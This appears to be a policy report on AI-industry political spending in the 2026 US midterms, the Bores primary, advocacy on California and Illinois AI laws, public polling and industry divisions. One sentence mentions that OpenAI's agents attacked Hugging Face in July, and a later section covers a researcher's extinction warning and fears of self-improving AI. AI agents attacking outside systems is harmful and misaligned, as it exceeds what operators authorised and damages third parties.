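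Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First later in 2025 to back candidates who want to regulate AI. It has the same design, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. A nonprofit called Public First Action oversees both. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU (2026). Anthropic had given nothing more by the end of June, when the group said it had raised $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). By September, half of the $80 million had come from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. That implies a second gift of about the same size.

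*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, reports that Anthropic barred any use of its money on elections. The restriction matters less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a nonprofit's staff and lobbying frees other donors' money for campaigns. Citation Needed's *Public First* also lists direct gifts of $1 million from Dario Amodei and about $2.2 million from five other Anthropic employees.

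Meta separately runs the American Technology Excellence Project, which aims partly to counter AI regulation in the states, according to Gold (2025) in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. The federal totals below do not include money spent on state races.

Voters could not see all of this money. Each network has a nonprofit arm that need not name its donors. When Public First Action passes money to a super PAC, the filing names the nonprofit but not its donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee disclosed only $50.3 million. The rest may have gone to the nonprofit arm or consisted of pledges.

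Some of the money is also hard to trace. The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that American Mission and Think Big had each sent over 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations gave mail centres as their official locations (Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026)).

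### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up after 34 years in Congress. He campaigned on AI safety and wanted compulsory independent testing of frontier models. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. At the time, he "wasn't even close to frontrunner status", according to Weigel (2025) in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Leading the Future's ads attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's backers.

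Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to Bloomberg's post-election tally, which NDTV Profit republished. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* puts spending in his favor at more than $19 million because it includes two other groups. You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen funds, spent $3.3 million. DREAM NYC, whose backers include AI workers, spent $2.5 million.

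Employees of AI companies also gave Bores's campaign more than $450,000 directly. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows 21 contributions from OpenAI staff, worth $57,500, even though OpenAI's president was funding efforts to defeat him. Anthropic staff gave $186,000.

Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won on 23 June with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third.

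Lasher had many advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for both Nadler and Governor Hochul, and both endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Those two sums total $18 million, which made the outside money on each side nearly even. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community* (2026) describes a race that focused heavily on Israel in the country's most Jewish district, though most of the leading candidates largely agreed on the subject. Geography may also have mattered, since Lasher represented the West Side in the state Assembly and Bores represented the East Side.

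The polls and betting odds do not show whether the attacks hurt Bores. When Leading the Future entered the race, the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10 percent chance of winning and Lasher 61 percent. On the eve of the vote, their odds were 31 and 68 percent, so both had gained at the expense of the other candidates. An independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind. Polls in May put the gap at four points or less, with some showing him ahead, and he lost by four.

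The attacks brought him national press coverage and helped attract the money that supported him, so he might have done worse without them. But he might also have won if nobody had spent against him, and no public evidence rules that out.

Much of his support arrived late. An FEC (2026) filing shows that Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3.9 million on the race by 9 June. Citation Needed reports a final total of $13.2 million, so the PAC spent about 70 percent of the money in the last two weeks, when many voters had probably made up their minds.

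Leading the Future spent $8 million but did not gain a friendly congressman. Lasher, who won, had promised to support a national moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, he pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores.

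### The November win rates

By Bloomberg's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won (85 percent), with two races still uncalled, and 10 of the 17 that Public First backed won (59 percent). These success rates are very weak evidence of which network had more influence.

A fund can get a high win rate by backing candidates who would probably win anyway. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 percent chance. Even if its money changes nothing, it should expect 38 winners from the first group and four from the second, or 42 out of 48. Leading the Future had 41 winners. Its win rate also leaves out the Bores race, where the network spent the most, because the rate counts only candidates the fund supported.

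White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A Fairshake spokesman advertised an overall success rate of about 92 percent.

No one has published an equally complete breakdown for the AI networks, but the available figures show a similar pattern. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, including Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, although it had spent more than $500,000 supporting each (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much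 For 'Leading The Future'*). One exception was Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who held a hotly contested seat against Scott Singer, a Republican whom Public First had supported with more than $850,000.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be decided. The losing side of those races received $74.7 million, but $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race, so the total mostly reflects crypto funding.

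#### South Carolina

The largest spending by AI funds in a competitive general election was for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her, much of it in the final weeks as her seat came under threat. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Carson, of Public First, concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

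He may be right, but one defeat can't prove it. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, and Democrats were winning in unlikely places across the country that night, including Texas. The campaign was also already in trouble when the money arrived. A fund that helps struggling candidates will often back losers, even if its ads gain them a few points.

The same national swing hurt Public First, whose losing candidates included several Republicans. Its win rate was lower partly because it chose to support both parties in a very good year for Democrats.

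#### Wiener and Rutinel

Public First's most useful victories for AI policy were the elections of two state legislators who had already written AI laws. Scott Wiener won a House seat in San Francisco. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, unseated the Republican Gabe Evans. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans, and You Can Push Back had spent $977,000 on Rutinel in the primary.

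Rutinel's race was competitive, so the spending could have affected the result. But he was also a Democrat challenging a Republican in a Democratic wave, which makes the effect of the spending hard to isolate. The effect on Congress is clearer, since two members will arrive in January knowing how companies negotiate over these bills.

### Primaries, where the money had more room

Spending on safe seats can be worthwhile. In a district that one party always wins, that party's primary determines who takes the seat, and few people vote in it. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries for this reason, believing it could make candidates better known there and shape their approach to AI. A November win rate does not measure any such influence.

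For example, American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising supporting Chris Gober, a Texas lawyer who won a crowded Republican primary, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). An unknown candidate has reason to be grateful for that much help from one donor, although Gober might have won without it.

Public First has the strongest claim to have changed a result. It spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who led her Democratic primary by little more than 1,000 votes (Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026)). With a margin that small, the ads could have decided the race by swaying very few voters. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so her win may have some effect on federal policy.

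AI and cryptocurrency groups often lost in the Illinois primaries in March, according to Fortune (2026), though Leading the Future helped Melissa Bean win her primary.

### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals range from about $50 million to well over $100 million.

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit, from Bloomberg | Leading the Future: at least $54 million; Public First: more than $63 million | The whole midterm campaign; Public First supplied its own figure |
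| Sledge, for The Intercept | $50.7 million for both networks | Primaries only, from FEC records |
| Citation Needed | Leading the Future: $37.3 million | Reported spending for or against federal candidates |
| Citation Needed | Public First: $23.3 million | The same, but apparently before its late spending |
| Stan, from White's tracker | $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate races |

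The totals drawn from federal filings agree closely when they cover the same spending. UA.News reports that Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on the primaries. Adding the $23.3 million for Public First gives Sledge's total of $50.7 million. Adding Leading the Future's $10 million for the general election to its $27.4 million gives Citation Needed's total of $37.3 million, within rounding.

Bloomberg's figures are higher, above all for Public First. According to Citation Needed's *About*, its tracker leaves out most spending on state races and anything groups do not report to the FEC, and some reports arrive late. Its page for Public First, for instance, does not seem to include the $600,000 spent against Evans. Gifts to other committees, such as the $3 million for Wiener's supporters, may account for more of the gap. The rest could be advertising by the nonprofit, but Public First has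 not published a breakdown that would show this.

The two networks said they had raised more than $200 million by July, when they had spent $44 million on candidates (CNBC, 2026). Unspent money can still influence a legislator who thinks it may be used.

### The donors' retreat

In September 2026 Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called the super PAC "so much of a distraction". Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) describes the second gift as already planned. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and attributes his decision to pressure from staff. Bloomberg also reported that employees reacted strongly after the Bores race.

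The investor Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to the Leading the Future network, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again. The same month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still finished the campaign with just over $20 million, and it says it will spend in 2028.

Bores lost his race, but the campaign against him seems to have cost Leading the Future $25 million from one of its largest donors, about three times what the network had spent to defeat him. The employees affected the network's budget more than the rival super PACs did.

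### Did legislators change their behaviour?

Defeating Bores was supposed to set an example for other politicians. In 2024 Fairshake had spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and many in Washington credited it with frightening Congress into friendlier views on cryptocurrency. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade association Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning politicians not to regulate AI without the industry's input, while Public First was promising support to those who led the push for regulation.

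The threat of election spending deters politicians only if they think they could be the next target. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing federal candidates, all of it against Bores, so it never made an example of anyone else. Brown then won back a Senate seat in November despite even heavier spending against him, which made his earlier defeat a weaker warning to other politicians.

Some politicians the network helped have not done what its donors wanted. It spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who endorsed state AI regulation. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. It also spent nearly $600,000 supporting Jimmy Panetta of California, who stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to its position.

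A politician's agreement with a network that funded them is weak evidence of influence, because both networks choose people who already agree with them. Public First spent about $1 million on Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who later co-sponsored the SAFE AI Act, but she had already introduced a bill on evaluating AI for nuclear risks. According to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, American Mission spent $260,000 on Jay Obernolte in May, days before he released the draft Great American AI Act. A bill that long takes more than a few days to write, so the money is very unlikely to have produced its preemption clause.

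Deterrence is harder to detect than support because its effect is mostly that legislators don't introduce bills. If a legislator dropped a bill or withdrew as a co-sponsor soon after a threat, that would be good evidence, provided emails or staff testimony gave the threat as the reason. Researchers could also compare legislators who faced a difficult primary with similar colleagues who didn't. If the threat worked, the first group should have become quieter about AI after Leading the Future targeted Bores in November 2025, or after he lost in June. The comparison would have to account for public opinion, which was turning against the industry at the same time and would encourage legislators to speak out.

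Events after June give little support to the idea of a general retreat by legislators. The Massachusetts Senate voted in July for the independent evaluations that OpenAI opposed, and members of Congress have since proposed stricter bills than any they had proposed before. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members would fear angry voters more than AI money. Some legislators may still have kept quiet, which a list of bills would not show.

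Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, so Leading the Future does not need to frighten many politicians. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they need at least four Republican votes. Half of the network's spending on federal candidates supported Republicans.

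## What has public advocacy changed in state AI laws?

Advocacy groups have influenced state AI safety laws mainly by drafting bills, testifying and requesting specific amendments, and less through public campaigns. Thousands of Californians asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047 in 2024, but he vetoed it. Some of the same groups backed SB 53 a year later. By the time a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew enormous attention in September 2026, California's legislature had finished its work for the year. Polls show that most Americans want AI regulated, but they provide much less evidence about which rules people want.

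### What advocacy groups do in a statehouse

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill and organises support for it. Its staff help the legislator's office with drafting, find witnesses for hearings and answer opponents' objections.

Testimony can make a technical danger concrete. When Illinois legislators considered SB 315, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project testified that three leading developers had found, in their own safety evaluations, that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Opponents could hardly dismiss this as an activist's exaggeration, because the companies had reported it themselves. Schweikert reported that Wisor's group also asked for changes to the bill's text.

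Some groups commission polls to show legislators that an idea is popular. Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations, found that 67 percent of Americans viewed them positively and 70 percent thought them "an important first step", according to Kalkar and colleagues. Few people outside AI policy have heard of these organisations, so many respondents were probably reacting to the pollster's description.

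Philanthropists fund much of the safety side's work. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, has received millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which distributes money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute received its largest gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Economic Security California Action belongs to the Economic Security Project, which Chris Hughes, another Facebook co-founder, helped start.

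Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so critics have reason to ask whether the groups he funds serve that company. But in 2024, the center's sister organisation was sponsoring SB 1047 while Anthropic was asking legislators to cut it back.

Companies fund most of the organised opposition. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce represent their members, and Google, Amazon and Apple have been corporate partners of the Chamber of Progress. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back the American Innovators Network, which spoke for start-ups in Illinois.

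Labour unions have focused on AI at work. In 2026 the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Governor Newsom signed the bill on 30 September.

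### The public campaign for SB 1047

By September 2024, SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk and its text was final, so its supporters could only try to persuade him to sign it. The bill's sponsors counted more than 4,000 calls to his office that month. More than 7,000 people signed a petition from Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies. Unions, youth leaders and the National Organization for Women also supported the bill.

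More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures, including Pedro Pascal, Alec Baldwin and the producer Shonda Rhimes, also wrote to the governor. They asked him to stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The letter attracted attention and showed that the coalition reached well beyond AI researchers. But the companies were disputing whether developers could meet the bill's requirements, and the signatories had no special knowledge of that.

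The opponents' campaign relied more on letters from companies, investors and members of Congress. One opponent, the Chamber of Progress, also released a rock song made with AI that urged Newsom to "veto the chains that hold us down".

Newsom noticed the argument over the bill, saying at a technology conference that it had "created its own weather system". He told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this, "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. If he was serious, a few people with access to him had more influence than thousands of callers.

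Calls organised by a campaign are a poor measure of public opinion. California has about 39 million people, so 4,000 calls came from roughly one resident in 10,000. The calls showed Newsom that the sponsors could mobilise their supporters, which he probably already knew.

Research on federal rule-making also suggests that the number of public comments has little effect on final rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on federal AI proposals. It excluded mass-comment campaigns because earlier research had found that they had little measurable influence on final rules. It also cites a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

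Advocacy groups can do well by that standard. In comments of equal length, civil society groups gave regulators significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. The comparison with Newsom is imperfect because federal agencies must consider comments and defend their rules in court, while a governor can sign or veto a bill for political reasons. Calls and petitions may therefore affect a governor more than an agency.

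### What the campaign left for SB 53

The campaign failed to prevent the veto of SB 1047, but Wiener based SB 53 partly on that bill. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, and they already knew which clauses the industry would fight hardest.

The attention may also have made it harder for Newsom to drop the subject after vetoing the bill, since a governor has less need to offer a replacement for a bill that few people have heard of. He announced his group of experts on the day of the veto and promised to work with the legislature in its next session. He might have done this anyway, because he had said in May that California had to respond to scientists who were asking for regulation.

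Nothing in SB 53 clearly came from the callers, the petition or the actors' letter, all of which had asked Newsom for a signature rather than particular clauses. The law does let any member of the public report a potential critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Governor's Office, 2025). SB 53 depended less on public pressure than SB 1047 had, because the companies had much less reason to resist it.

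### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena at his home. OpenAI had issued the subpoena, a legal demand for documents, in its court battle with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from restructuring.

Calvin made the episode public on X on 10 October, 11 days after Newsom signed the bill. He wrote that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to imply that Musk was behind them all. He said that Musk did not fund Encode and that Encode had not handed over the documents.

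Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief supporting Musk's position. He argued that this raised fair questions about who was funding the group, and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation.

Kwon had a point about the brief, since a company that suspects its opponent of secretly funding a supposedly independent group can reasonably ask about money. But OpenAI also asked for Encode's communications about SB 53, which had little to do with a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure. Those requests would make sense if OpenAI believed Musk was paying for Encode's lobbying, but it could have found that out by asking about payments.

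Other groups received subpoenas. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists and congressional offices his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. Some of OpenAI's staff were uneasy, including Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

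The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, and no public evidence connects them to the late cuts in its text. They could still affect later bills. A group with a few employees has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and legislators or company insiders may be less willing to write to an advocate whose messages could end up in court.

### Stories, expertise and legislators' attention

Advocates can send legislators evidence or a story. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, compared the two in a field experiment on American state legislators. In late 2021, working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI policy.

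Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails combined one of three approaches with one of two themes:

- The approach was a story, expert information with fact sheets, or basic background on the think tank. The background emails served as the control.
- The theme was either economic and technological competition or AI's social and ethical effects.

One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Another described growing competition between the United States and China. Schiff and Schiff then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

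Compared with a basic email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the basic email, about 128 would have responded to the expert one and 134 to the story. The ethical theme did as well as the economic one in both parties.

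*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) also reports that legislators in states without AI laws were significantly more likely to respond. Those in well-resourced legislatures were too, so the states with the least expertise of their own could be the hardest to reach.

The experiment measured attention, not votes. Clicking takes little effort, and an aide may have done it. The emails asked legislators to learn about AI, not to support a bill, and no lobbyist was emailing them opposing arguments. Most legislators in 2021 had also probably never had to take a position on AI. Still, because the emails were randomly assigned, their content probably caused the difference, which suggests that a little-known group can get legislators' attention with few resources.

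A personal story can help pass a child-safety law when it comes with a specific proposal. Maria Raine's teenage son, Adam, died by suicide, and she says a chatbot "coached" him. In September 2026, Newsom signed a law inspired by Adam's story that requires chatbot operators to take measures to protect children, according to Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026). A year earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have kept minors from using many chatbots.

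New York followed in October with a law that bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for children, Boston 25 News reported. The advocacy group Common Sense Media praised both states' laws.

Campaigners for AI safety bills cannot point to a victim like Adam Raine, because the disasters they want to prevent have not happened. They have had to rely on expert forecasts, companies' test results and warnings from people who work in the industry.

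### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most widely read of those warnings came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI until July 2026 and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. He thought Anthropic understood the stakes but was locked in a race, and that American companies could still agree to slow down. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces the thread.

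The posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Colleagues at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he considered current models a fairly low risk.

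Newsom signed two AI laws the next day, which makes it tempting to connect the events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August | California's legislature passes its last bills of the session |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, on outside assessors and auditors of AI |
| 10 September | Newsom signs laws on children's online safety |
| 18 September | Newsom issues executive order N-9-26 |
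| 30 September | Deadline for Newsom to sign or veto the session's bills |

Given the dates, Coxon could not have affected the wording of these laws or legislators' votes. Coxon could still have influenced Newsom's decision to sign, but the governor probably needed little persuading. SB 813 carried out a recommendation of his own expert panel, and OpenAI had endorsed both bills. He signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him in 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026). Coxon may have affected when Newsom signed, since the governor had three more weeks to decide.

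He affected how people talked about the laws. In a California State Senate statement, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said people had learned "just this week" that the most powerful AI systems "pose real threats to humanity". Newsom called for national rules "that match the urgency of this moment", CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

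The executive order of 18 September is a more plausible result of the resignation. It brought forward some of the two laws' deadlines by about a year. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), it also raised the possibility of placing independent assessors inside frontier AI companies and requiring a government-verified "kill switch". Newsom's administration later recommended a cap on the computing power developers use for automated AI research. This addresses Coxon's main fear, that AI systems would start to improve themselves.

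But Newsom had other reasons to act. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the heads of the largest developers were asking for regulation. Emails or testimony from the governor's staff could show how much the resignation mattered, but none are public.

Coxon's thread also drew responses from members of Congress. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to block state AI laws in 2025, called it "highly concerning". Representative Lori Trahan said it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines", and two months later she revised her FRONTIER Act to let stricter state laws survive. The thread may not have prompted that revision, since much else had happened by then, including an election. If Congress passes the revised bill, it may help the states more than anything Newsom signed the week of the thread.

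Coxon seems to have changed the public's view of AI less than politicians' view. In late September, 53 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Quinnipiac did not ask about extinction in that question, so people may have become more worried about it without changing their answer.

### What the polls measure

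Americans have said in several polls that they want AI regulated. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64 percent think AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

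Advocacy groups report similar figures. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 percent of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76 percent of respondents wanted companies to prove their systems are safe before release. The table lists these with results from academic and media polls, including Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

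| Poll | Respondents | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% yes, 9% no |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | 1,320 US adults | Has the government done enough to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
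| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should the most powerful systems have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% yes |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or quickly to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 carefully |
| Demand Progress, October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Should companies have to prove their systems safe before release? | 76% yes, 12% no |
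| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | How much did data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |

#### Wording

Demand Progress, which campaigns for tougher regulation of technology companies, lists its question about proof of safety right after one that mentions AI developing biological and nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. If respondents heard the questions in that order, the first may have made them more cautious when answering the second.

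But a sponsor's influence cannot fully explain the public support for AI rules in these polls. Gallup asked similar questions for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. Gallup found that 80 percent of adults want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and 72 percent want independent experts to test AI products, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

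The answers a poll offers can affect its results as much as the question does. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders cited a poll showing that Americans "overwhelmingly" wanted to ban superintelligence and pause AI development until there were clear safety standards. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent preferred to slow down, 14 percent to continue at the current pace and 5 percent to speed up, according to Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("86% of Americans support imposing independent safety standards on AI companies"). Many people who would accept a pause in a yes-or-no question may choose something milder when a poll offers it.

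Some respondents also want things that are hard to combine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports on a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, found that most want to slow AI down but also think the United States must develop it faster than China. A legislator who has to choose between these goals gets little guidance from the survey.

Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is one of the better ones because it mentions a drawback, but it does not settle OpenAI and Anthropic's dispute in Massachusetts. "Independent safety standards" could mean either compliance audits or independent risk evaluations. Both companies could therefore cite the 86 percent result, OpenAI to support the Illinois law and Anthropic to support the Massachusetts amendment.

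People who support regulating AI don't necessarily want states to do it. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. Both supporters and opponents of preemption can cite those figures.

#### Priority

Legislators risk little by ignoring a popular policy unless it affects how people vote. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters in the same Quinnipiac survey said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails. But it is easy to say this in a poll when no other issue is competing with AI safety.

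In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) applies the figure to "AI and data centers", whereas Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* applies it to data centres alone. Nazzaro and Frazin also report that voters' main concerns were the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. A voter can name several major factors, so the 56 percent does not mean that AI decided most people's votes.

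Opposition to a data centre is also different from support for an AI safety bill. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills, while 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. But the two attitudes overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose data centres nearby.

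Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, including a ban on construction in Ohio. Lau and colleagues reported that many candidates running in the states also responded to public pressure by promising action on data centres and digital surveillance.

Voters who care about AI safety have a harder time knowing whom to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI. Only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

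Legislators sometimes follow the public's attention. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million tweets with messages from members of Congress and found that public discussion of AI tended to come first when it concerned economic effects, but not ethical ones. The messages date from 2017 to early 2021, before most voters had used a chatbot, so legislators may now respond to a wider range of worries.

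## Does a divided industry make stricter laws more likely?

A split among AI developers probably helps a strict bill a little, mostly by affecting its details, but it has not been enough to get one passed. SB 1047 failed even though the industry was divided, and Illinois's SB 315, the strictest state law so far, passed with OpenAI and Anthropic on the same side. Political scientists have studied business lobbying on more than 200 issues in the United States and Europe, and have learned a good deal about when business wins but much less about splits within a single industry.

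### How a split can help a bill

Legislators who vote for a strict bill can expect opponents to accuse them of driving jobs away. If a leading developer supports the bill, they can answer that a company with billions of dollars at stake wants it. The company can also pay for a poll to find out whether voters agree. Four days before the Massachusetts Senate passed its AI rules, State House News Service's *Poll* (2026) reported on an Anthropic-sponsored survey in which 65 percent of Massachusetts residents were more concerned about AI's dangers and 16 percent were more excited about its benefits. Voters also supported the type of framework in the bill.

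A developer knows which tests it can run, how long it takes to investigate an incident, and what it can publish without helping attackers. Advocacy groups drafting a clause have to guess at much of this. SB 1047's reasonable care clause, for example, closely follows Anthropic's proposal.

A supportive company can also undermine the claim that a rule is unworkable. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress complained that SB 315 would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors". But Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that the law's requirements mirrored safety testing that leading companies already did, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. Once one developer says it can comply, others have to explain why they can't. Sometimes they have a good answer, as Meta did about its open models. Fernandez's remark did not fully answer Kovacevich, who objected to outside auditors, not to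 testing.

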